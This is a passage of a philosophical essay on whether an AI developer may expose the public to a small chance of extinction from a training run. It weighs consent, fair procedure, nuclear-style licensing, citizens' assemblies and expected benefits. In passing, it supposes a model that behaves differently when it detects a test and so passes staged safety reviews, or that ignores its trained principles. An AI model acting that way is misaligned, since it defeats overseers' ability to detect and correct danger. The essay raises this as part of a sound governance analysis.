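So far everyone has agreed that the risk is 1%. In practice people would disagree about the odds, though they may want exactly the same thing. The patient and the child disagree because their interests conflict, and no experiment could reconcile those.

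A different estimate of the risk can reverse the verdict even if nobody's values change. In the example with the patient and the child, the patient has the stronger claim if the risk is below about 11%, and the child does if it is higher. If the risk were 20%, running now would mean that the child lost 16 years on average and the patient gained fewer than eight. Aaronson says he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development. By that limit, he would have to favor stopping if he accepted Häggström's double-digit odds.

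Rawls's rules of inquiry do not help much, because they let citizens rely on science only where it is uncontroversial, and neither the company's estimate of 1% nor a critic's 20% would qualify. If nobody may use a disputed estimate, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. Häggström puts it on developers, and Scanlon's test gives him some support. Most people would lose a few years' progress if developers waited and the critics were wrong, but they would lose everything if developers went ahead and the company was wrong. The patient, though, would lose everything in either case, and could fairly object to a rule that required certainty.

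What the 1% measures also matters. Frick means the chance given what people know, and he allows doctors to use a vaccine that will fail particular children if identifying those children would be too expensive. This permission depends on there being "justifiable limits" on what doctors should spend to find out. A developer that skipped an affordable test could not defend itself by saying that, as far as it knew, the risk was only 1%. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* goes further and argues that complaints should depend on objective risk. On that view, if a flaw in the system's design already made disaster certain, the staff's low estimate would not weaken anyone's complaint.

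People who agreed on the odds would still have some disputes. *Contractualism and risk preferences* (Scharding, 2021) points out that people differ in how much risk they are willing to take, so some could reasonably reject any threshold set for everyone. For example, a cautious parent might refuse a bet that was good for their child on average, and it is hard to call that unreasonable.

### Good reasons in a closed project

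The atmospheric-ignition study shows how a project can reason carefully and still not justify itself to outsiders. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, used methods that any trained physicist could have checked, and their argument didn't depend on any religious or political view. People anywhere could have accepted it as evidence about the size of the risk.

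They never got the chance, and Saunders notes that even Congress knew almost nothing about the project. Opinions still differ on how strong the calculations were. Saunders believes they had put the matter beyond reasonable doubt before the test in July 1945. He says he could have accepted the test on that basis, but probably not with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. Häggström is more troubled by the physicists' remark that further work was "highly desirable". But he cites the report containing that remark as a 1946 document, so it cannot show that officials read the warning and ignored it before the test. If anything, it shows that the physicists still had questions afterwards.

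The calculations were also an incomplete justification, because they showed that ignition was very unlikely but not why the small remaining chance was worth taking. The reason for taking it was the war. Many Americans would have accepted that reason, but people in neutral countries might have wanted a say before anyone risked their lives for it.

### Secrets

Defenders of the Manhattan Project can argue that publishing its reasons would have helped the enemy, and AI companies can argue something similar about their models' dangerous abilities. Saunders accepts that secrecy is sometimes right, but he thinks it should be justified by a specific threat, not a general fear of leaks. He also suggests asking about hypothetical cases in advance. Congress could have debated how much risk of ending life on Earth is acceptable in a weapons test without learning that anyone was building a bomb, although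 such a strange debate might have revealed the secret. AI companies do not have this problem because everyone knows what they are building.

Contractualists discuss a similar choice about hazardous waste. City officials must move some waste that could damage people's lungs. If they warn the public, a few curious residents will climb the barriers to look and get hurt. If they move the waste secretly, fewer people will be hurt, but none of the victims will have had a chance to avoid it. Most contractualists prefer the warning, partly because people should not have to live under officials who hide a danger because they think the public would react badly. A warning about advanced AI is less useful, since people can't stay indoors until the danger has passed, but those who know about a training run can at least object to it.

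Companies can keep the details secret without hiding the risk. Independent experts with security clearance could read everything, question the engineers and publish their estimate, along with the reasons they can safely give. To give the public grounds to trust them, the experts should have no money in the company, and critics of the run should choose some of them. They should also publish their disagreements. If three experts put the risk at 1% and two put it at 10%, an average would hide that important difference. The woman who lost at the tribunal would still have to take part of the case on trust, but she would be trusting experts who don't profit from the run.

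### Can the public follow the argument?

Even if developers kept nothing secret, most people could not check a technical argument about an AI system. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of legitimate government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens cannot accept or reject a justification they cannot understand. Rost considers a possible future in which a superintelligent AI holds political authority, and concludes that better institutions would not solve the problem there.

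Companies run by humans are a much easier case. Rost contrasts superintelligent rule with bodies such as central banks, whose experts know more than the public but only to a limited degree. Few voters can check a central bank's models, but other economists can, and they can explain in plain language where they disagree. The same is true of a safety argument written by human engineers. But if a company relied on an AI system's own proof that its successor was safe, and no human could follow the proof, the managers would be in the same position as the public. The only reason they could give would be that they trusted the AI system.

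People who cannot follow an expert's argument often judge the expert by their record, as most patients do with surgeons. But a record is poor evidence about rare, irreversible disasters. If each run carried a 1% risk of disaster, a company would still have an 82% chance of completing 20 runs safely, so a clean record would do little to distinguish it from a company whose runs carried no risk.

### Does a good reason give a right to act?

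Simmons would call all this irrelevant, since he denies that an arrangement's merits give anyone rights over a particular person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reply on Rawls's behalf. In a democracy, the people bound by the laws also make them, so the conditions under which citizens may justly coerce one another can create political authority as well as justify it. This reply plausibly defends a democratic state that permits the run, at least towards its own citizens. It doesn't defend the company, because the people the company endangers have no share in running it.

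Some critics, including David Enoch in *Against Public Reason* (2015), question whether legitimacy requires public justification at all. A related worry is that theorists correct citizens' mistakes and prejudices before asking what they could accept, and a real person may not care what an improved version of herself would say. The company might tell the woman that she would accept the run if she were better informed, but she could reply that the company had not informed her.

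Gaus tries to keep the imaginary citizens close to the real ones. He asks what people would believe after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning, starting from the values they already have. A company could test a claim about what people would believe with a deliberative poll like the one Pettit suggests. If most participants still rejected the run, it would be hard to keep saying that reasonable people accept it.

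They might well disagree, with the patient's family on one side and the child's on the other. Each family could understand the other's reasons, and neither would have to be mistaken. In that case, even if the company had honestly described the risk and the benefits and dropped every argument that only its shareholders could accept, reasons alone would not have settled the decision.

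## Can a fair procedure settle who may be put at risk?

The patient's family and the child's family may never agree about the training run, but they might agree on a way to decide. People who think a result is wrong often accept it because they accept how it was reached. *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, an article on public health ethics, gives the example of a fair trial, where someone who believes the defendant is guilty can still accept a "not guilty" verdict as legitimate.

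The alternative is to treat a decision as legitimate only if it is correct. In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, the philosopher David Estlund points out that after a close vote nearly half the voters may think the result mistaken, and on this view they would also call it illegitimate. The two families would still be in dispute, because each would recognise only a decision in its favour.

### Tossing a coin

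If fairness is all that matters, the families could toss a coin. Each side would have the same chance, and bribery couldn't affect the result. Estlund says that nothing could be fairer, and he uses this to object to theories that base the authority of democracy on fairness alone. Hardly anyone would feel bound by a law chosen by coin toss. If a vote has more authority than that, it must have some other merit, and Estlund suggests that we expect voters' opinions to be at least a little more intelligent than a coin toss. With a coin toss, the training run would have an even chance of approval whether the risk was 1% or 50%.

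Holding a debate first doesn't solve the problem. The families could argue for a month and then toss a coin between the proposals that still had supporters. This would be just as fair, but it would waste whatever they had learned.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects replies from defenders of fair procedure. Thomas Christiano argues that only democracy publicly treats people as equals. Daniel Viehoff and Niko Kolodny argue that only democracy avoids making some citizens subordinate to the decisions of others, though tossing a coin would avoid that too. A vote also tends to select what most people think best, which a coin toss does not. These are good reasons to give every citizen a vote, but they don't make it acceptable for voters to ignore the evidence when other people's lives depend on the result.

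Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, thinks that expertise does not by itself give someone authority, even if good decisions matter. He asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than a patient does, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Many of those who know most about the training run work for the company, but the people it puts at risk have not consented to let them decide.

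Estlund holds that a decision is legitimate if it comes from a procedure that tends to decide well, and if people of all reasonable outlooks could recognise that it does. His model is the jury. A jailer may not release a prisoner he believes innocent, even if he is right. The verdict binds him because the trial included evidence, cross-examination and careful discussion. If the jurors had picked the guilty at random, he would have little reason to respect their choice.

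Some defenders of democracy trust large groups more than Estlund does because of a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. It concerns a vote between two options, one of which is correct. If three voters decide independently and are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time. With 101 such voters, it is right about 98% of the time. But if each of the 101 is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. Estlund thinks the theorem doesn't apply to real democracies. It would be unreliable for the training run, because voters who relied on the company's figure of 1% would all be misled if that figure was wrong.

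He therefore claims only modest accuracy for democracy, and thinks it comes from people discussing their reasons with one another. Voters do badly on political quizzes, but he notes that parents also do badly when pollsters ask them about raising healthy children, and many of those parents may still make good decisions.

Modest accuracy may be enough for most laws, but it is not enough for a decision that nobody can reverse. If 100 companies applied to a review body, and ten of their training runs would cause human extinction, flipping a coin would approve five of those ten on average. A review body that was right nine times out of ten would still approve one on average, and a single such run would kill everyone. Courts also make mistakes, but an appeal can free an innocent prisoner. Estlund accepts that the authority of mistaken decisions has limits, and extinction would seem to lie beyond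 them. He also asks for the best procedure that people could generally accept, or something close to it, but even the best one available might be too inaccurate to justify approving any of the 100 runs.

His theory is also hard to apply to risk, because it is about authority. He thinks that refusing to accept the authority of a fair and reasonably accurate procedure would be wrong, and that such a refusal has no force. But he contrasts authority with "coercion or other invasive actions", where consent works differently. The argument might show that the woman who lost at the tribunal has a duty not to sabotage the run, but it is much less clear that it gives the company permission to risk her life.

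### Four conditions from health care

Health services regularly make decisions that leave some patients without treatment. Some countries first set up national commissions to write principles for rationing, according to Daniels (2000) in *Accountability for reasonableness*. Critics found the principles too general and unclear to use. People disagree about how much priority the worst off should get, and about whether benefits to many people can together outweigh a large benefit to a few. The second disagreement is much like the one between the patient's family and the child's. Daniels proposes that people who can't agree on principles should look for a fair process instead.

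He developed the proposal with the psychiatrist James Sabin, and Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness: an update*, state four conditions:

1. **Publicity:** the process must be open about the grounds for its decisions.
2. **Relevance:** decisions must rest on reasons that those with a stake in them can agree are relevant.
3. **Revision:** new evidence and arguments must be able to change a decision.
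4. **Enforcement:** something must ensure that the process meets the other three conditions.

They report that public health systems in Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Sweden explicitly apply the framework.

An AI company could meet the publicity condition by publishing its reasons for the training run, leaving out dangerous technical details. Timing matters more here than in health care. A patient who learns next month why a hospital refused a drug can still appeal or go elsewhere, but an explanation of the training run is useful only if the company publishes it before the run starts.

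The relevance condition depends on a common purpose, though it also doesn't depend on anyone being able to correct a mistake. Hospital managers and patients share the goal of meeting health needs fairly on a limited budget, which helps them agree on which reasons count. Investors, patients and people who want nothing to do with AI have no such goal in common.

Rationing is also unavoidable, because a health service that can't pay for every treatment will leave somebody without, whatever it decides. The company could choose not to start the run. The patient's family would answer that the patient will die if the company waits. That is true, but the patient would die of an illness, whereas going ahead would put the child in a danger that the company had created.

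The revision condition depends on mistakes being correctable. A committee that wrongly refuses to pay for a drug can change its mind after seeing new trial results. This comes too late for patients who have already died, but it helps later ones. Daniels counts on such learning, since he expects people to work out their principles gradually as they deal with real cases. If a training run killed everyone, there would be no later cases in which to apply what was learned.

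A developer could still partly meet this condition by dividing the run into stages and letting a review body test the model after each one. The reviewers could then withdraw their approval while doing so still mattered. But staged review works only if the danger shows up in tests before it becomes uncontrollable, and a model that behaves differently when it detects a test might pass every stage.

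Enforcement can come before or after a decision. In health care, a court can order an authority to reconsider a refusal it never explained. For the training run, enforcement would again require a body that can suspend the work.

The rules should make approval harder than refusal, for example by requiring four votes out of five. A company can apply again after a wrongful refusal, but a wrongful approval might leave nobody alive to reconsider it. Such a rule would treat the two families unequally, but the risk also affects them unequally.

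A committee's membership also matters. Daniels discusses a study of two committees that made decisions about new medical technologies, one for heart disease and one for cancer. The single lay member of the heart committee was less effective than the three on the cancer committee. One member of the public on a panel of AI engineers might likewise be less effective than several would be.

### How to license a nuclear reactor

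A nuclear reactor puts its neighbours at risk without each one's consent. In the United States, before building or running a reactor, a company must apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and show that the plant would meet the NRC's safety standards.

Members of the public can ask to intervene. According to the NRC's *Public Involvement in Hearings*, they must raise at least one admissible "contention", an objection that would entitle them to relief if they proved it. They normally also need standing. Someone who simply dislikes nuclear power will not be allowed to intervene, but a neighbour with evidence that the cooling pumps are too weak might be. A successful petitioner becomes a party to the case and can present evidence.

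The entry rules used to be looser. Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the NRC's standards were very general, according to an agency memo. Hearings then grew longer and longer, and the agency re-examined those standards. In October 2026 it finished a new rule intended to settle most contested cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). Hearings will start soon after the agency admits a contention, without waiting for its staff to finish their technical review. This should save months, though objectors may have to argue their case before they know what the staff have concluded.

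The NRC can refuse a licence even if no neighbour objects, and courts can review its decisions. In a case described in *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals* (Patel, 2026), an appeals court let the agency keep using a generic analysis of severe accidents when it renews licences. The objectors lost, but a body outside both the company and the agency considered their complaint.

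The NRC has also stated two safety goals in a policy paper. An average person near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people living in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. These goals are not regulations, but they have influenced the agency's rules and guidance.

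Other accidents kill very roughly one American in 2,000 each year, so the first goal is about one death per two million people a year. At 1%, the training run would expose each person to 20,000 times that risk.

Even a run that met the goal might be too dangerous. If 10,000 people live near a reactor, a risk of one in two million means an average of 0.005 deaths a year. The same risk to eight billion people means an average of 4,000 deaths. The goal limits the danger to each individual, which makes sense when most of the country lives far from any given plant. It doesn't account for the special loss if everyone dies at once.

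Regulators also know much more about reactors than about AI models. They have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, and many plants are similar enough for a single analysis to cover them. A new AI model may have abilities that no earlier model had, so an estimate of 1% for the training run would depend far more on judgment. If the NRC applied its method to AI, the estimates would be less reliable.

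The hearings also give foreigners little protection. This is a minor gap for most reactor accidents, but it would be a central failing for the training run.

Finally, an independent regulator can come under pressure to approve projects. In September 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules under an executive order to refocus on encouraging nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. A government may reasonably want more reactors, but if it also wanted more AI, people at risk would have cause to worry about an agency that took its orders.

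### What AI companies have asked the public

No company has put a training run through anything like a reactor licensing hearing, but several have asked the public for advice. The political theorist Hélène Landemore reviews the main attempts in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they did | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Community Forum, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Discussed harassment in virtual reality in small online groups | Two smaller forums on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024 |
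| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Proposed and voted on principles for a model | A model trained on the principles, less biased in some areas than the standard one |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | Ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants | Built prototypes for gathering public views | Nothing near the scale of OpenAI's reach, in Landemore's view |
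| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Told an AI interviewer how they used AI and what they hoped for from it | Anthropic wrote its next constitution in-house |

The second project, run with a nonprofit organisation, used a method called constitutional AI, in which a company writes down principles and trains a model to follow them. Anthropic normally wrote the principles itself, but here it used ones the public had chosen. Landemore takes the resulting model's lower bias as evidence that public input can improve a model. This is encouraging, but a company could have achieved the same improvement without consulting the public, by hiring better philosophers.

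In all four exercises, the company kept the final decision. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's programme, says it never grew to match the company's resources. The teams may have learned a good deal about consulting people from the prototypes, but nobody outside OpenAI gained any power over its decisions.

Anthropic's 2025 interviews reached about 80 times as many people as the 2023 project, but the users described their habits and hopes, whereas the Americans in 2023 voted on rules. Everyone interviewed was already a customer, so the interviews left out people who avoid AI, including those who avoid it because they think it is dangerous. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. A small team inside the company wrote it, with advice from some outside experts and from the model itself, but without a public vote.

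Anthropic could defend this by saying that a thousand Americans have no more right than its own staff to write rules for users in 159 countries. That is a fair criticism of the sample, but it is a reason to ask more people.

### Can a thousand people decide for eight billion?

Landemore wants to ask as many people as possible. AI companies would start at once with a global online consultation, using chatbots that already reach around a billion people. Within months, this could produce a draft statement of what people want AI to do and never do. People from different countries would then discuss the draft online. After that, national and local citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global assembly. A citizens' assembly is much like a deliberative poll, except that its members try to agree on recommendations.

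According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she has argued elsewhere that a group with diverse perspectives can decide better than a more uniform group of experts. If she is right, assemblies would both treat people fairly and answer Estlund's challenge. A farmer, a nurse and a retired soldier might each notice a danger that engineers had overlooked.

She admits that her first step has problems. The users of a few chatbots are not a fair sample of humanity. The companies would control the models that summarised people's answers, and those models favour some views over others. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* which compared 25 leading models with people in 88 countries and found that some models' answers were more secular or more individualist than those of any society in the survey. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later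 generations corrected the exclusion instead of throwing the constitutions away. This is a reasonable defence of an imperfect draft, but no later generation could correct a decision that led to extinction.

A company short of time might ask a model to predict what people would say instead of consulting them. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, cite research from the same year which found that such simulations still fall short of standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions. Even an accurate prediction would have the same weakness as hypothetical consent, because the people would not have decided anything.

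A real global assembly of 1,000 people would have one member for every eight million people on Earth. It would include about 40 Americans and 180 Indians, but usually nobody from Iceland. The sample could still reflect the world's opinions fairly well, but almost everyone's only part in the decision would have been a tiny chance of being picked.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to arguments that judge democracy by how often it finds the right answer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she thinks these arguments imply that citizens should defer once somebody has found that answer. In her view, democracy treats every citizen as an equal authority to whom others owe a justification, and nobody has to defer blindly. An assembly with binding powers would require blind deference from everyone outside it.

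Suppose 60% of the public oppose the training run, and the assembly is initially divided in the same way. After a month of hearings, 60% of its members support the run, while the public, which has not heard the arguments, still opposes it. The assembly may now be better informed, but its views no longer match those of the people it is supposed to represent. If its decision were binding, the majority who oppose the run would have to accept a risk of death based on the judgment of strangers.

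A global assembly would differ from a jury in both its authority and the scope of its decisions. A defender of assemblies could cite juries as a precedent, since twelve jurors already bind millions of people who never attended the trial. But juries apply laws made by elected legislatures, and they usually decide about one defendant. The members of a global assembly would decide how much danger everyone should face, and so far nobody has authorised them to do it. The philosopher Fabienne Peter thinks the general worry about deference is overstated and that a democratic system may sometimes require people to defer, but somebody would have to set up that system first.

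The assembly could also give advice and leave the decision to a wider vote. Ireland did this in 2018, when it held a referendum on abortion after a citizens' assembly had recommended changing the law. Supporters of the training run would then have to persuade the public with the arguments that had persuaded the assembly. This largely answers Lafont's objection, but a worldwide referendum would be very hard to organise, and many governments would not allow an honest one. Landemore doesn't expect her global constitution to be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which campaigners and governments cite even though no court can enforce it.

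### How a model behaves and whether to build it

In *Public Constitutional AI*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2024) argues for rules with more force. He says that when a company writes a constitution for its models, it asks the public to trust it with important political choices. He proposes that citizens help draft the constitution through hearings, assemblies and online consultations, and that the law require or strongly encourage developers to use it in training every frontier model that operates in those citizens' country. Unlike Landemore, he wants each political community to write its own constitution, because he thinks authority depends on shared experience and public argument.

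This would take the final decision away from the company. It would also let countries disagree, so a French model and an Indian one could handle religion differently. But a French constitution wouldn't help Indians if an accident in France could kill them too.

Abiri states that his proposal assumes constitutional AI works as its developers claim. That assumption is sensible for questions about how a chatbot should discuss religion. For the training run, it sets aside most of the problem, because much of the 1% risk may come from the chance that the finished system would not follow its principles. Such a system could ignore principles written by the public as easily as those written by engineers.

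The companies' experiments mostly asked people how a model should behave. This is like asking the neighbours of a planned reactor what to do with its electricity. Even if their ideas were excellent and the operator followed them all, the neighbours would still not have agreed to live next to a reactor. Similarly, the Americans who voted on principles for Claude had no vote on whether Anthropic should train a more capable model.

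A procedure for deciding whether to build would have to allow the answers "no" and "not yet", and start before the company had spent billions of dollars on the training run. Participants could say how much risk of extinction they would accept, for what benefits, and whether they would wait five years to reduce that risk. An assembly would be well suited to these questions, because they concern what people value and its members would have time to understand them. Experts would still have to judge whether the risk from a particular run was below the accepted limit.

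## Do expected benefits, or rivals who would build it anyway, justify the risk?

Assemblies and tribunals take time, and people die while they deliberate. About 60 million people die every year, most of them from diseases. Suppose the 1% training run would produce a system able to prevent a quarter of those deaths. Waiting five years for a safer run would then let 75 million people die, nearly as many as the 80 million the run would kill on average. If the system could prevent a third of all deaths, the delay would let 100 million people die, more than the run would kill on average.

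Defenders of AI development can fairly complain that critics often count only the deaths AI might cause. They can point to economic growth, which would matter most to people who are now poor, and to protection against other dangers, which is Aaronson's reason for accepting some risk of extinction. To illustrate his argument with invented numbers, suppose that without advanced AI humanity has a 10% chance of destroying itself over the next century, through nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If AI halved that danger but added a 2% risk of its own, the total risk would fall to about 7%, so refusing AI would leave humanity in more danger.

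Critics reply that preventing a death usually means postponing it, and that most of the people saved would be old. If 75 million of them each gained ten years, the total gain would be 750 million years. An accident would take perhaps 40 years from the average person, so its 80 million expected deaths amount to 3.2 billion lost years. The other dangers are also small enough to allow some time for care. In the invented example, each year without AI adds only about 0.05 percentage points of risk, so a five-year wait would be worthwhile if it cut AI's own 2% risk by more than 0.25 points.

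But nobody knows the true figures, and with different ones the expected benefits could outweigh the risk. The run would then be a good bet, but its defenders would still need to show that the company could make that bet on everyone's behalf. They would have to argue that good results can give an actor the standing to pursue them.

### Authority from good results

The English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham rejected the social contract because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he believed that binding contracts are possible only once a state exists. He thought a law is legitimate if it contributes to the citizens' happiness. By that standard, a training run with good enough expected results would need no consent, hearing or vote, unless these improved the results.

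Rawls and Jeremy Waldron object that this reasoning will convince only the people who stand to gain. The philosopher Christopher Wellman tries to give the others a reason too. He thinks everyone has a samaritan duty to help people in serious need, so a state may restrict one person's liberty because of "the benefits it provides others". A healthy child who gained nothing from the run might then have a duty to accept some of the danger to help the dying patient. However, Wellman's argument assumes that only a state can rescue people from the perils of living without one, whereas a narrower medical system might rescue the patient without endangering the child. Duties of rescue are also usually modest, and many people would doubt that a passer-by must accept a 1% chance of drowning to save a stranger.

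Joseph Raz pays more attention to each individual. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His main answer, the normal justification thesis, is that a person has authority over someone who would act better on the reasons they already have by following that person's directives than by working things out alone. For example, a novice diver who wants to surface unharmed will probably do so more reliably by obeying an instructor's timetable than by guessing. The instructor's order then replaces the diver's own calculations.

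The company's engineers would seem to pass Raz's test if leaving AI to them helped people live longer, since nearly everyone has reason to want a long and healthy life and the engineers know more about AI than nearly everyone. But knowing how a model behaves doesn't tell an engineer how much danger a stranger should accept for the chance of a cure. Raz also limits his test to matters where deciding well is more important than deciding for oneself, and whether to gamble with one's life may not be such a matter. And the company gives the people endangered by its training run no instructions to follow, as an instructor gives a diver.

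The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz objects that Raz's test cannot rule out the legitimacy of a rational, expert dictator. *The Limits of Razian Authority* treats this objection as stronger than the complaint that Raz places no limits on what an authority may order. Hershovitz's objection would apply equally to a company that claimed the right to decide because it knew best.

A defender might accept all this for ordinary times but argue that an emergency justifies an exception. Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter ask whether undemocratic decisions could be legitimate when threats to life are enormous, the evidence for what to do is robust, and democratic politics is failing to act. A government facing a deadly pandemic with a well-tested vaccine might meet these conditions. A developer who believes that only advanced AI can save humanity from threats of its own making might meet the first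 and last conditions, but would struggle to meet the second. If experts cannot agree whether the run carries a 1% or a 20% risk, they can hardly have robust evidence that it is the remedy.

### When refusing is wrong

Defenders can also question whether a refusal of consent always counts. Suppose that after a plane crash, a flight attendant trying to help the injured tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says, and he refuses to accept her orders. Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, presents a theory he calls normative consent. He thinks that Joe's refusal is wrong and therefore void, so Joe is under her authority just as if he had agreed. This holds even when she makes a small mistake, such as sending him for bandages when fresh water is more urgent. Otherwise Joe would escape a duty by being despicable. Most philosophers already accept that some agreements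 are void, such as an agreement to become a slave, and Estlund asks why a refusal should never be void.

He also thinks that if Joe's refusal would have been void, it makes no difference whether anyone asked him, because asking would have given him only a "morally trivial choice". A company that has asked almost none of the eight billion people at risk could argue similarly that they would be wrong to refuse the run, given the lives it might save, and that the company may therefore go ahead as if everyone had agreed.

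The theory gives the company much less than that, because a great benefit is not enough to make a refusal wrong. Estlund imagines a believer who wants help building a temple to the true god. Strangers may refuse, even though the temple might be enormously valuable, but it would be wrong for them to refuse to help save someone from drowning. Curing the dying patient is something like a rescue, though slow and uncertain, while faster economic growth is more like the temple.

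A void refusal of authority also creates only a duty to obey, not a permission to interfere with another's person or property. Suppose a friend has lent you a car several times, and you now refuse to lend yours, which you don't need, for a trip to the cinema. You are wrong to refuse, but your friend still may not take the car. Estlund allows that a roommate who always refuses to let you play music eventually loses the power to forbid it, and admits he has no general rule for telling such cases apart. Still, exposing someone to a 1% risk of death is much more like taking the car than like playing music.

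### "Some bad things"

Altman made a public version of the argument from benefits in October 2026, when he told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, he was talking about hacks, scams and misuse, and said he would not give up AI's benefits for a promise that none of these would happen. He thought the world should refuse the gravest dangers, such as seriously losing control of AI. Without this context, his remark sounds like the taxi driver telling the passengers that they ought to accept the jump. Stanciuc worked from Politico's quotations and had not seen the full interview, but *Sam Altman says the world should accept 'some bad things'* (Sunil, 2026) reports the same exception for the gravest dangers.

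Altman was also answering people who think AI is so dangerous that one laboratory should control it and share out the gains. He called that "a completely unacceptable trade-off". His remark is therefore mainly a defence of letting the public use AI. That defence is reasonable for scams, because courts can punish swindlers, banks can refund victims, and legislators can tighten the rules afterwards.

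But the interview does not settle whether the training run is justified. No one can reduce the chance of losing control to zero, so a person who rejects that risk still has to say how small it must be. A month earlier, in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), Altman called the next generation of models "sobering for everybody", so he seems to think the danger is real. He was also recommending a bargain that the world has neither accepted nor rejected.

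### Two percent, thirty-five times

Aaronson calls the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from AI that person's "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. He treats it as a matter of individual judgment, which is honest but a poor basis for policy, because everyone has to live with the same risk. If Aaronson's limit prevails, someone who would accept only a one-in-a-million risk could still be exposed to a 2% risk. Häggström calculates that even one in a million would mean 8,000 deaths on average, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product.

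As Häggström reports it, Aaronson's 2% limit covers continued AI development as a whole, which would make it stricter than it sounds. Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25% in 2023, at least five times that limit.

The limit allows far more total risk if each company applies it to each new model. If every release carries an independent 2% risk of extinction, the chance of survival first falls below half at the 35th release, when it is about 49% (0.98^35).

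If releases are independent, learning that one was safe gives no reason to change the risk estimate for the next. This is true of coin tosses but doubtful for AI models, since companies build them with similar methods and learn from earlier ones. The table compares some possibilities, each with a 2% risk for the first release.

| How the risk behaves | Chance of extinction within 35 releases |
|---|---|
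| Each release carries an independent 2% risk | 51% |
| A shared flaw, if it exists, makes the first release fatal; otherwise all are safe | 2% |
| Even odds that all releases are safe or that each carries a 4% risk | 38% |
| The risk rises by 0.2 percentage points with each release | 86% |
| The risk falls by a tenth with each release | 18% |

The 51% figure assumes independence for convenience, and the true figure could be much higher or lower. A defender can fairly argue that 51% is too high if the danger comes from a flaw common to all models that would appear early, or if engineers get better at preventing accidents. A critic can argue that it is too low, because more capable models could do more damage and hide their faults better.

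Whichever row is closest, limiting the risk of each release does not limit the total risk. A total limit of 2% spread equally over 35 independent releases would allow each one a risk of about 0.06%, or roughly one in 1,700. The 1% run alone would use half of that total limit. Rival companies would share the limit, so none of them could know how much was left unless some body kept count and could refuse further requests.

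### A fair exchange of risks

Limiting the total still doesn't determine who gains. Hansson argues that informed consent requires a right to opt out, but his test for acceptable risk is different. He accepts a risk to someone only when it belongs to a fair system in which people across society take risks, and only when that system leaves the person at risk better off.

This test is stricter than Bentham's because each person has to benefit. Saving 75 million patients would not make up for the danger to a child who gained nothing. But this test applies to a whole system, so someone who gets little from one training run could still benefit from AI development over a lifetime.

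Driving comes close to being fair because road users impose risks on one another and all benefit. AI development cannot be fair in the same way, because humanity would not last long if everyone had an equal right to start a training run with a 1% chance of causing human extinction. It could be fair only if people shared the benefits and the control over who may take the risk.

Sharing the company's profits would give each person little. If a company worth $1 trillion gave half its shares to humanity, each person's portion would be worth $62.50. Sharing economic growth could give people much more. The world produces over $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so if AI raised output by a tenth, dividing the increase equally would give each person at least $1,250 a year. For a farmer who lives on $2,000 a year, this might well make the bargain worthwhile. A rich person would gain little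 from the money but might gain a great deal from the medicines, if they worked and arrived in time.

People who lost their jobs would need more than an equal dividend, which might still leave a translator or a bookkeeper worse off. Häggström expects that even a successful transition would "wreak havoc in every sector of the labor market". The arrangement would also have to be binding before the run started, since a company that had already succeeded would no longer need anyone's goodwill. Only governments could collect and distribute money on this scale, and people in poor countries would depend on foreign governments to keep paying. A company that relies on Hansson's test therefore needs other institutions to make its bargain fair.

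### Whose bargain is it?

Even if the expected benefits justified the risk, and everyone at risk could expect to come out ahead, the run might still not be the company's decision. Eighteenth-century republicans imagined a benevolent despot who gave his subjects a just and efficient system of law. If benefits could legitimate power, this despot would be legitimate, which they thought absurd. Pettit makes the same objection to several modern theories, including Raz's, though he grants that he groups them only loosely. He also cites the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's related complaint that a ruler who imposes benefits on people usurps their judgment about their own interests.

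Suppose a neighbour sold your house for twice its value while you were on holiday. You would be richer, and you might even have accepted the offer yourself. But the neighbour would still have made a decision that was yours to make, and you could object to that while agreeing that the price was good.

Defenders can correctly reply that nobody owns the future of humanity as someone owns a house, so somebody has to decide. But this is a reason to find a body that can decide for everyone, and it doesn't give whoever happens to have the computers a special claim to decide. The company's forecasts would still be useful as evidence. Pettit expects a state under its people's shared control to deliver many of the benefits that other theorists treat as the source of legitimacy.

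### "Someone else will build it"

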